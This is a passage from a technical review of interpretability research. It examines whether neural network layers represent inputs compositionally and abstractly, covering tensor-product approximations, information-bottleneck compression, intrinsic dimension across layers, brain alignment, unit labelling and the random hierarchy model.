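where the matrix W and the constant b turn the summed table into a vector of the right size. As a small example, let A, B and C have the one-number vectors 1, 2 and 3, and let the first and second positions be (1, 0) and (0, 1). If W and b change nothing, "CA" becomes 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (3, 1), while "AC" becomes (1, 3).

Their method, DISCOVER, fits this formula to the vectors of a trained network by minimising the squared error. It learns the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b, but the researcher must specify the roles. McCoy and colleagues then replace the real vectors with the approximations, run the rest of the network, and record how often the output is still completely correct. Unlike TRE, which counts every deviation, this test counts only those that affect the network's behaviour.

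The first tests used small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. Training each of four architectures ten times on each task gave 120 networks. With approximations whose roles combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right, average accuracy was 97.3 per cent for one combination of architecture and task and above 99 per cent for the other eleven. Accuracy was poor with roles that ignored order, except when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, because their original order did not matter.

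Success also did not depend simply on the number of adjustable values. The 729 roles based on a letter's two neighbours did worse than the 21 two-sided positions. However, a two-sided position combines the position from the left with the position from the right, so the success of these roles does not show that a network uses both. In the reversing networks that McCoy and colleagues examined first, positions from the right alone did almost as well.

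### Results in large language models

The next tests used seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen3-14b and GPT-OSS-20b. McCoy and colleagues took the vector at the full stop after a list or sentence and trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from it. For simple sentences of subject, verb and object, the transformer reconstructed the words perfectly from both the real vectors and the approximations. For lists, it did about as well with the approximations as with the real vectors.

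More complex sentences were reconstructed more accurately from the approximations than from the real vectors. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 96 per cent with the approximations and 71 per cent with the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues think that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and that the formula removes the noise. But the formula receives the correct words and positions, so it can restore details that the real vectors have lost. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the real vectors contained all of this information.

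These tests do not show that the language models themselves use the structure, because the separate transformer was not part of those models. McCoy and colleagues therefore studied GPT-OSS on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. At every layer, they replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input with approximations, then let the model generate its answer. The approximations worked best with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and with each token's vector modelled as a record of that token and all earlier ones. With these roles, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

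Another test is to edit single parts of a representation. Changing the third letter of a list from Z to U means subtracting the formula's vector for "Z in third position" and adding the one for "U in third position". This worked almost perfectly in the small networks. Across 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, the output changed as intended 90.3 per cent of the time on average. Edits such as changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34, succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time, and moving an adjective from the object to the subject succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

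Editing only the affected token's vector was usually enough to replace a word. Moving a word to a new position succeeded much less often unless McCoy and colleagues also edited other tokens' vectors. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's token, and its position in the structure across more tokens. These experiments give stronger evidence than a low reconstruction error because they show that the model's output depends on the parts. However, a simple program could solve all the tasks perfectly, so the results may not extend to ordinary text.

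### Combinations missing from the fit

A good fit does not by itself show that the network combines words with positions systematically. With large enough filler and role vectors, the formula can give every word-position pair its own unrelated vector. It would then be equivalent to an additive model in which each position is a concept and the possible words are its values.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when they fitted the formula. For the letter networks, the fitting data never had C in third position, although it had C in other positions and other letters in third position. If the pairs had unrelated vectors, the fitting data would give no basis for predicting the missing one. The best strategy would then be to place the familiar letters correctly and guess the order of the remaining n letters, which succeeds with probability 1/n!, or one time in six for three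 letters.

The approximations beat this baseline by a clear margin for all the letter networks except the transformers trained on interleaving. They also beat it for the full-stop vectors of all seven language models and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. So in most of these networks, the vector for a word in a position is at least partly predictable from the vectors for the same word in other positions and for other words in the same position.

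This result seems to conflict with evidence that networks often fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Linzen (2020) in which networks whose training data contained "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. They propose that a network may develop compositional representations only for combinations that appear in its training data.

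McCoy and colleagues argue from a thought experiment about word2vec, an early method that stores a separate vector for every word. After training, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place, however orderly the other vectors were. Larger networks instead compute the vector for a new combination with weights they also use for familiar ones, so the structure could carry over. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether their explanation applies to these networks, and their tests cannot settle it because they withheld pairs from the formula but not from the networks' training. To test the explanation, researchers would have to train a network without a particular pair and then check whether the formula still predicts that pair's vector.

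## Measuring compression and dimension layer by layer

Tree reconstruction error and additive R² require a list of parts, so they can't measure a concept that the researcher leaves off it. Measures of compression avoid this problem because they count the bits or directions a layer's representations take up, whatever those representations encode.

Researchers take compression as a sign of abstraction because discarding irrelevant detail makes a layer simpler, but losing the relevant concept does too. How simple a layer is also depends on whether simplicity is measured in bits or dimensions. Identifying one of Layer A's four averages takes only 2 bits, yet the averages span three dimensions. A single activation that recorded brightness to ten decimal places would span one dimension but hold about 33 bits.

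### The information bottleneck

The mutual information between an input X and its representation T is

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X) is the average number of bits it takes to identify the input, and H(X|T) is the number it still takes once T is known. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that training leads each layer to keep what the input reveals about the label Y and to drop the rest. Their criterion, the information bottleneck, is that a good layer makes

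I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

as small as possible, where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth. Suppose that the four combinations of shape and colour are equally likely and the label is the shape. With β = 2, the possible layers compare as follows:

| What the layer keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) − 2·I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Colour only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
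| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of these four, the layer that keeps only the shape does best for any β above 1.

The information that a layer T holds about the input X, written I(X;T), never rises with depth, even in a random network. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main claim was therefore about changes during training. They reported a short fitting phase, in which the layers gain information about the label, and a much longer compression phase, in which they lose information about the input. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each training step from a small sample of examples, and believed that compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

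Their networks were small, with up to seven hidden layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. The input was 12 binary numbers, which makes 4,096 possible patterns, or 12 bits. Each hidden unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. To calculate the information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical.

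The result depends heavily on the bins. A trained network contains no randomness, so if every pattern produces a different vector, the vector identifies the pattern and I(X;T) is exactly 12 bits throughout training. For continuous inputs, the true value can be infinite (*Information Bottleneck*, 2021). The estimate can fall only because the bins merge nearby activations.

A single unit that computes tanh(wx) shows how this happens. Suppose its inputs are ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5 and ±0.7, all equally likely. With a weight w of 1, the eight activations fall into different bins, and the unit appears to hold 3 bits. If training raises the weight to 20, four activations land in the top bin and four in the bottom one, and the estimate drops to 1 bit. The activations still differ, so narrow enough bins would recover all 3 bits. A ReLU unit with bins of the original width gives 2 bits at either weight,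 because it sets the four negative values to zero and a larger weight only spreads the positive ones further apart.

### What later estimates settled

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested the claims that training has two phases, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the randomness of gradient descent causes compression. They concluded that none of these holds in general. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes their central comparison, between a network with tanh units and the same network with ReLU units. The tanh version compressed, but in the ReLU version, information about the input seemed to keep rising in every layer except the last, which had S-shaped units. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the ReLU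 networks still generalised well.

Saxe and colleagues also found that compression still appears when every training step uses all the examples, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. They found too that when part of the input is irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers compress that part during fitting, not afterwards, even though the total information about the input may keep rising. Measuring only the total can therefore miss the selective forgetting that the theory was meant to capture.

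Better estimators did not restore support for the original claim. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used estimators that adapt to each network's activations and found compression even with activation functions that do not level off. But the amount varied a lot with the activation function and the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh.

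*Information Bottleneck* avoids estimation by giving each activation a limited set of possible values, so that the mutual information is finite and can be computed exactly. Among the hidden layers, only the last compressed, and only with tanh. Wide networks lost no information even at low precision, because many coarse activations together still identify the input. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, calls the findings on supervised networks inconsistent.

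The disagreement is partly about when to count two representations as the same. A fall in I(X;T) is evidence of abstraction only if it still appears when the bin width changes and the lost information concerns irrelevant details. Training does not generally produce a compression phase in every hidden layer, and networks can generalise without one.

### Two ways to count dimensions

Dimension measures how many directions the representations vary in, but not how finely they vary along each one. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a cloud of representations locally. A thread wound through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it extends in three directions.

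A common estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. Let μ = r₂/r₁, and suppose that the density of points is constant out to r₂. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is (1/m)^d. That is the same as the chance that μ exceeds m:

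P(μ > m) = m^(−d).

The natural logarithm of μ then exceeds t with probability e^(−dt). This is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/d, which gives the estimate

d = 1 / (average of ln μ).

If the average log ratio is 0.05, the dimension is 20. At that dimension the second neighbour is typically 3.5 per cent further away than the first, whereas on a line it is typically twice as far away.

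The estimated dimension depends on scale. Up close, the thread is a thick cylinder with three dimensions. Similarly, the random scatter in Layers A and B fills all three directions, so with enough images TwoNN gives about 3 for both. A related estimator called GRIDE reduces the effect of this noise by comparing the distances to more distant neighbours, the k-th and the 2k-th. Researchers then look for a range of k in which the estimate is stable.

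The participation ratio counts linear directions instead. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th uncorrelated direction, it is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The participation ratio equals n when the variance is spread equally over n directions, and falls towards 1 as one direction comes to dominate. In Layer A, the averages have a variance of 1 in each of three directions, so the ratio is 9/3 = 3. In Layer B, the variances are 4, 1 and 1, so the ratio is 36/18 = 2. Layer B still varies in three directions, and its ratio is lower only because the averages are more spread out along the shape axis.

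Like the abstraction score, the participation ratio changes when a researcher rescales coordinates. Adding the brightness coordinate of ±10 from the earlier example to Layer A lowers its ratio from 3 to 1.06, although the layer now varies in four directions. The enormous activations in language models could also lower the ratio. The participation ratio can also be much higher than the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the representations. For example, if each of 100 units responds to a different position along a line, the representations spread over dozens of linear directions, although one coordinate is enough to describe them.

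### The hump across layers

In convolutional networks that classify images, intrinsic dimension rises and then falls with depth. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports that Ansuini and colleagues discovered this "hunchback" pattern in 2019. The fall fits the idea that later layers discard information that doesn't help to choose the class. If so, the most abstract layers are the low-dimensional ones near the output.

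Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about language models. They studied five models of about 7 billion weights, each with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token. They recorded the last token's vector for 20-token passages from three collections of text and estimated the dimension with GRIDE from 10,000 passages at a time. The dimension was in the tens everywhere, but it peaked between about layers 6 and 20 in four of the models and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth, OPT. The peak was much lower for text with its words in random order and absent in untrained networks, so it depends on both training and structured input.

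To find out what changes at the peak, Cheng and colleagues compared which passages are neighbours in different layers. They took each passage's nearest neighbour in layer A, found its rank among the passage's neighbours in layer B, and averaged these ranks. They scaled the average so that 0 means layer A fully predicts the neighbours in layer B and 1 means it predicts nothing about them. Nearest neighbours at the peak tended to be far apart in the model's first layer. However, peak layers from different models predicted each other's neighbours well.

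Probes gave similar results. Towards the peak, they became less accurate at identifying a passage's length and the particular words in it. Their accuracy on tests of word order and semantic coherence was highest at or near the peak, as was their accuracy in detecting positive film reviews and toxic comments. Cheng and colleagues therefore interpret the peak as the point where the model first completes an abstract analysis of its input.

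After the peak, accuracy on these tests stays roughly constant while the dimension falls. A layer can therefore keep the abstract information in fewer dimensions, so high dimension may accompany extracting that information without being necessary for storing it. Because the probes had a hidden layer and did not have to transfer to new contexts, they show that the information became available but do not show that a concept has the same direction in every context.

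Models whose peak started earlier predicted the next token better (the rank correlation between starting layer and prediction error was 0.65). A higher peak also tended to go with lower prediction error, but this correlation (−0.46) was not significant. Both correlations use 15 points, one for each combination of model and text collection. The points come from only five models, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent points would be.

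Some language models have shown a different profile. Mabrok measured six smaller transformers, with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, and found that their representations occupied 1 to 3 per cent of the available dimensions. Mabrok calls the profile an hourglass, which suggests that it narrows in the middle rather than peaking there.

### Varying the degrees of freedom in text

The number of dimensions in ordinary text isn't known, so in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) generated sentences in which they could control how many things vary. Their longest sentences had 17 words, with 12 slots for a nationality, a job, an animal and so on, each with 50 possible words. In the freest version they filled every slot independently, which gives 12 degrees of freedom. In the others they tied neighbouring slots together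 in groups of two, three or four, leaving 6, 4 or 3 degrees of freedom without changing how often each word appeared. They also made a copy of each version with the words of every sentence in random order.

Lee and colleagues call the freer datasets more compositional because they express more of the possible combinations. Compositionality in this sense is a property of the text, not of the layer. A layer's vectors might vary more when the text does, whether the layer represents each combination by adding the vectors of its parts or gives each combination an unrelated vector.

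Linear dimension here is the number of directions needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance. In trained models, both linear and intrinsic dimension were higher for text with more degrees of freedom. Intrinsic dimension was about 25 higher for the version with 12 degrees of freedom than for the version with 3, a larger gap than the 9 added degrees, perhaps because each word brings many properties with it. Linear dimension grew in proportion to the width of the model, whereas intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens.

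Shuffling the text separated the two measures more clearly, lowering the intrinsic dimension and raising the linear one. The Pythia models were published with versions saved during training, and in these, shuffling began to lower the intrinsic dimension around step 1,000, just before scores on language tasks started to climb. The ordering by degrees of freedom was already there at the start of training, because untrained layers pass on the variety of their input. Only the effect of shuffling is therefore good evidence that training organised the representations around meaning.

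Lee and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension reflects meaning and linear dimension reflects surface form. As further evidence, they compressed each dataset with gzip, a file-compression program, and used the compressed size as a measure of surface complexity. This size had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with linear dimension in seven of nine models, but never correlated significantly with intrinsic dimension.

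The lack of correlation between file size and intrinsic dimension is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Tying slots together lowers both, but shuffling increases file size and lowers intrinsic dimension. Combining these effects can bring the correlation close to zero even though intrinsic dimension follows surface complexity perfectly within the unshuffled text.

### Compositionality as a ratio of description lengths

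File size is a crude version of an idea that can also define compositionality for representations themselves. In *A complexity-based theory of compositionality* (2025), Elmoznino and colleagues start from Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces some data. Let Z be a layer's representations of a set of inputs. The shortest way to describe Z may be to give each input a short string of symbols, W, together with a function that turns the symbols into vectors. The definition is

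C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W),

where K(Z|W) is the length of the description that remains once W is given, namely the function and any corrections to its output. The ratio is high if the symbols say a lot and the function that interprets them is simple.

For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 inputs, each a random combination of one of 16 colours and one of 16 shapes. Naming a combination takes 8 bits, so W takes 80,000 bits. If storing one vector takes 1,000 bits, an additive layer needs 32,000 bits for its 16 colour vectors and 16 shape vectors, plus a few bits for the rule itself. A layer with an unrelated vector for every combination needs 256,000 bits for its 256 vectors.

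| Layer | Symbols W | Function | C(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of a colour and a shape vector | 80,000 | 32,000 | 3.5 |
| Unrelated vector for each combination | 80,000 | 256,000 | 1.3 |
| Same vector for every input | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

The last row shows that this definition avoids a weakness of tree reconstruction error, which gives a constant layer a perfect score. The researcher also doesn't have to choose addition or any other rule, because the shortest program determines both the symbols and the function. But the ratio depends on the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs the additive layer would score 26, so layers can be compared only on samples of the same size.

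No algorithm can compute K for arbitrary data. A compressor gives an upper bound on K, but there is no general way to tell whether a much shorter program exists. For example, a short program can print a million binary digits of π, but gzip finds no pattern in them. C(Z) is a ratio of two such lengths, so it can be too high or too low, depending on which length the approximation overestimates more. In practice, researchers have to restrict the possible symbols and functions, which brings back some of the choices that the definition was meant to remove. The online code for probes also gives a practical upper bound, but for labels instead of representations.

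### Dimension and correct answers

If dimension marks a stage of processing, it might also show when a model settles on an answer. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) tested this in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions and 28 openly available models. At each layer they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's vectors. They also multiplied the vector in the residual stream by the model's final output weights to see whether the result already gave the right answer.

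The dimension of the updates that each layer's small feed-forward network adds to the stream rose and then fell across the layers, while the dimension of the stream itself changed more smoothly. On science questions, the sharpest rise in accuracy always came after the peak. Joshi and colleagues interpret the fall as compression towards a decision, but stress that the evidence is only correlational. The output weights are also tuned to the last layer, so an earlier layer may already hold the answer in a form those weights cannot decode. In that case, the jump in accuracy would reflect a change in format after the model had reached its answer.

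A simple explanation for the low dimension near the output is that the model only has to choose between a few letters in this test. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the last layer's dimension further. In arithmetic problems without answer options, the larger Pythia models began to answer accurately just after the dimension reached a low point, so the relation between accuracy and the peak in dimension does not hold for every task.

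Dimension was a poor predictor of which model does better. Ansuini and colleagues, among others, had reported that the last layer's dimension tracks accuracy. Joshi and colleagues also found lower dimensions in more accurate Llama models, but the correlation's strength varied widely between datasets. The correlation disappeared when they included only models that beat the baseline accuracy, so most of it may come from the difference between models that can do the task and models that can't.

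### Brain responses as an outside check

Recordings of brain activity offer a way to check a layer's representations without first choosing concepts to probe for. The researcher trains a linear map from the layer's representations of some text or speech to the brain activity of people who heard the same words, then tests its predictions on new recordings. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension also predicted brain activity best. They proposed that models first compose an abstract representation and then use it to predict the next word.

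Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, extended the test to six language models and three speech models. They used brain scans of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, and recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine people who had heard one half-hour podcast. Across the layers of all nine models, the rank correlation between dimension and accuracy in predicting brain activity was 0.72 for the scans and 0.43 for the electrodes. Accuracy in predicting the next word did not explain the pattern, because in the language models it was always greatest in the last layer, while the layers that best predicted brain activity lay 40 to 70 per cent of the way up.

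Two smooth curves that both peak in the middle will correlate strongly whatever their causes, and neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. The training of Pythia-6.9b provides more persuasive evidence, because the peak in dimension moved during training and eventually settled at the layers that best predicted brain activity. One speech model, WavLM-base-plus, did not fit this pattern. Its correlation for the scans was −0.14, apparently because the model matched low-level responses to sound.

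Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also tested whether high dimension by itself improves predictions of brain activity. They gave each word a random vector, passed it through random wave-shaped functions, and raised the intrinsic dimension by adding more functions. Predictions from these features levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04 with brain activity, even at dimensions above 150, while the best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 at lower dimensions. Training WavLM-base-plus to predict the brain scans raised both its dimension and how much semantic information probes could read from it. High dimension therefore looks like a side effect of learning many useful features.

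In a study of vision, the best layers came slightly later. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used descriptions of 906 photographs to predict brain scans of eight people who had seen the photographs but not the descriptions. In the two language models that did best, prediction peaked just after the last high-dimensional phase, as did the match with people's judgements of which photographs were similar.

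Bavaresco and colleagues also compared which photographs were close together in the models and in the brain. For brain regions that respond to faces and bodies, the match was again best soon after the high-dimensional phase. For regions that respond to places, it was poor until much later layers, peaking at layer 46 in one model. The most brain-like layer therefore depends on the brain region, and a good match doesn't show that a layer encodes any particular concept consistently.

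### Whether abstraction lowers or raises dimension

The image results suggest that abstract layers have few dimensions, while the language results suggest that they have many. Part of this conflict comes from differences in method. Cheng and colleagues note that Valeriani and colleagues, who studied transformers for images and proteins, found semantic information concentrated where the dimension falls. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and looked for semantic information with a nearest-neighbour classifier, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained probes.

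The tasks also differ. An image classifier has to output only the class, while a language model predicts the next word, and almost any property of the passage may help it do so. Both kinds of network may expand their representations while they extract properties and contract them as they approach an output. If so, the dispute is mostly about whether to call the expanding or the contracting layers abstract.

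We cannot determine this from dimension alone. A layer whose averages are (s, c, t), where t is +1 for a striped object and −1 for a plain one, has a participation ratio of 3, the same as Layer A's. Its abstraction score is 1 for all three concepts, whereas Layer A scores 0 for shape and colour. Deleting the third coordinate lowers the ratio to 2 in both layers. In Layer A, this removes the interaction and raises the scores for shape and colour to 1. In the other layer, it destroys the information about stripes and leaves the scores for shape and colour unchanged.

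To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need crossed inputs and a way to split each layer's variance into parts due to concepts, interactions and irrelevant details. If abstraction lowers dimension, the variance from interactions and details should shrink as dimension falls, and probes for the concepts should transfer better to new contexts. If abstraction raises dimension, probes for additional concepts should start to transfer where dimension peaks, and the extra directions should encode those concepts.

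Constraining the dimension of different layers while a model processes language, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, would test whether the model needs the extra dimensions. If abstraction happens in the layers where dimension peaks, restricting those layers should damage judgements of meaning more than an equally severe restriction elsewhere. It should also damage them more than it damages judgements about surface details such as sentence length.

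## Testing whether later layers build on earlier ones

In BERT, probes can detect parts of speech in earlier layers than coreference, and in image networks an object's class becomes easier to read with depth. These results show the order in which concepts become readable, but not whether the network computes later concepts from earlier ones. In Yang and colleagues' linear networks, for example, the abstraction score can rise with depth because each layer stretches directions already in the input, without any layer combining two concepts into a third.

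For example, suppose a first layer has three activations: s and c, which are shape and colour as before, and t, which is 2 for red squares, −2 for blue circles and 0 for the other two combinations. The next layer has to output the product sc. One network computes it from shape and colour, as |s + c| − 1, and another computes it from t, as |t| − 1. The two networks give the same output for every image. In both, a linear probe can read shape and colour from the first layer but can read sc only from the second.

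A researcher can tell the networks apart by changing c from −1 to +1 while each network processes a blue square, without changing s or t. The first network's output switches from −1 to +1, the output it gives for a red square. The second network's output stays at −1, because it relies on t, a stored template for whole combinations.

Changing a part of a network is more informative than removing it. Setting c to 0 makes the first network output 0 for every image, which shows that the network relies on c but not what c does. Many kinds of damage make a network fail, but few would make it treat a blue square exactly like a red one.

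### Labels for single units

Early attempts to replace Zeiler and Fergus's pictures with numbers measured only which concepts appear in which layer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled the units of convolutional networks automatically. They combined several image collections whose labels cover nearly 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, parts of objects and whole objects. A convolutional unit has one activation for each position in an image. For each unit, they kept the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent, and compared these with the regions that show each concept:

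IoU = area in both regions / area in either region.

If a unit's regions and the lamps in the images each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. When the two areas are equal, an overlap of 8 per cent of each area is enough, so a "lamp detector" may respond mostly to other things.

Of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, the first two were dominated by colours and textures, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Bau and colleagues asked people to check the automatic labels for units with a recognisable meaning. The raters accepted 37 per cent of these labels in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth, compared with 82 and 91 per cent of human-written labels, respectively. The automatic labels are therefore least reliable in the early layers, partly because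 the collection has too few low-level concepts.

Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the fifth layer. This mixes the layer's 256 units but preserves all distances between representations. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. The next layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network would classify images just as well. The rotation would not change the abstraction score or additive R² either. Unit labels measure whether concepts line up with single units, but a network can compose concepts even when they don't.

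A single word often describes a unit badly, so Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical formulas such as "water or river, but not blue". Their search started from single concepts and repeatedly extended the ten best formulas by one concept. In the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. One unit with the single-word label "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent detected a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things.

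A unit with a well-fitting formula does not necessarily help the network. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some of its units responded to crude cues, such as the word "man" appearing in the first sentence but not in the second. The better a formula fitted a unit, the less accurate the network tended to be when that unit was active (correlation −0.60). In the image network, a better fit tended to go with higher accuracy (correlation +0.31).

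The search for a formula can also miss the best one, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco note in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) that a formula covers only a unit's highest activations. A more basic problem is that the researcher combines concepts to describe the unit, but the network may not combine them to compute its activation. A unit that fits "water or river, but not blue" may receive no input from units for water, rivers or blue. Mu and Andreas analysed only one late layer in each network, so their results cannot show whether its units build on such units in earlier layers.

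*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) adds a causal test. In a scene classifier, removing four of the 512 units in one layer lowered accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy over all scenes barely changed, from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. Recognising ski resorts therefore depends on a few units. To test whether the network builds "ski resort" from simpler concepts, such as snow, researchers would also have to change the units for those concepts in an earlier layer and check whether the ski-resort units respond as predicted.

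### Subnetworks for single subroutines

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for separable parts in a network's computation. In one of their tasks, a network sees four images with two shapes each. In three of the images, one shape lies inside the other and touches it. The network has to pick out the fourth image, which breaks this rule. It could use two subroutines, one for "inside" and one for "contact", or a single template for the whole arrangement.

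After training a network on the task, Lepori and colleagues froze its weights and learned a mask that switches some of them off. The mask had to keep as few weights as possible while letting the remaining subnetwork judge "inside" and ignore "contact". They then tested this subnetwork on images that broke only the "inside" rule and images that broke only the "contact" rule. If the network has a separate subroutine for "inside", the subnetwork should do better on the first group. Removing the subnetwork from the full network should impair judgements of "inside" more than judgements of "contact". If the network instead uses a single template, neither test should show a difference.

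They ran three such visual tasks on two convolutional networks, and grammatical agreement tasks on a small four-layer BERT. The results were mostly as expected, but the removals gave mixed evidence. In one task, a ResNet seemed to handle "contact" in a small separable subnetwork, but a rule about number involved weights throughout the network.

Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, so a mask may find a useful subnetwork even among random weights. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on untrained networks. Three of their results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from this baseline, while the others did. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in BERT but did not clearly help in the image networks.

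The removals are causal evidence that some networks compute the two subroutines at least partly separately. They provide less evidence about whether later layers build on earlier ones, because a subnetwork can include weights from many layers, and the two subroutines could run in parallel, with their results combined only near the output.

### A grammar with known parts

Researchers can more easily test whether later layers build on earlier ones when they know exactly how the data are generated. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates inputs from a random grammar. Each class produces a short string of high-level features, each of these produces a string of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Every class and feature can produce m interchangeable strings, called synonyms, and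 no string represents two different features. The network must predict the class from the lowest-level features alone.

The following small grammar has two classes, two levels and two spellings for everything:

| Symbol | First spelling | Second spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | AB | CA |
| Class 2 | AC | BA |
| A | xy | zx |
| B | yz | xx |
| C | zy | yx |

To generate an input for class 1, we might choose AB, then xy for A and yz for B, which gives xyyz. Replacing xy with its synonym zx gives zxyz, which is also in class 1. Each class has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 inputs, so there are 16 in total. One half of the input is not always enough to identify the class, because A appears in both positions in both classes.

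A network that recognises synonyms can replace each pair of letters with one feature and then replace the pair of features with a class. Nobody tells the network which pairs are synonyms, but it can learn this from how often each pair occurs in each class. For the first pair of letters, the counts are:

| First pair | Feature | Inputs in class 1 | Inputs in class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | A | 2 | 2 |
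| zx | A | 2 | 2 |
| yz | B | 0 | 2 |
| xx | B | 0 | 2 |
| zy | C | 2 | 0 |
| yx | C | 2 | 0 |

Synonyms have the same counts, while pairs that spell different features very likely have different counts in a large random grammar. Cagnetta and colleagues analyse a simplified network with one hidden layer that sees only the first string. In the first training step, the change in each hidden activation depends only on these counts, so synonyms end up with nearly the same representation if there is enough data.

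The amount of data matters because chance differences between the counts in a small training set can hide the real ones. Suppose there are n_c classes and v features at each level. The v features have mv spellings in total. Within one class, the choices at the L levels give m^L possibilities, or about m^L/(mv) for each spelling. A random count of size n typically varies by a fraction 1/√n of its size, so the real differences between spellings have a relative size of about

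(m^L / mv)^(−1/2).

Of P training examples, about P/(n_c m v) have a given class and a given spelling in a given position. The relative sampling error is therefore about

(P / (n_c m v))^(−1/2).

The real differences become detectable when the two are equal, at

P* ≈ n_c m^L.

This approximation assumes a large m, so it does not apply to the small grammar above. With 8 classes, 8 synonyms for everything, three levels and strings of two features, P* is 4,096, out of 16.8 million possible inputs. A fourth level raises P* to only 32,768, while the number of possible inputs grows to about 280 trillion.

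In experiments, deep convolutional networks needed about as many examples as the formula predicts. Networks with one hidden layer needed a significant fraction of all possible inputs, as did deep networks in the "lazy" regime, where training hardly changes the hidden features.

Cagnetta and colleagues also measured each layer's synonymic sensitivity, which is the average squared distance its representation moves when synonyms replace all the strings at one level, divided by the average squared distance between the representations of two random inputs. It is 0 when the layer represents synonyms identically. With enough training data, the networks became insensitive to the lowest-level synonyms from layer 2 onwards, to those at the next level from layer 3 onwards, and so on. They needed about as many training examples to become insensitive to synonyms as to succeed at the task.

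This is stronger evidence that later layers build on earlier ones than a sequence of probes would be, provided that each layer receives input only from the layer before it. Once layer 2 no longer distinguishes xy from zx, later layers cannot match the input against stored strings of letters, so they have to work from the features or from something equally coarse.

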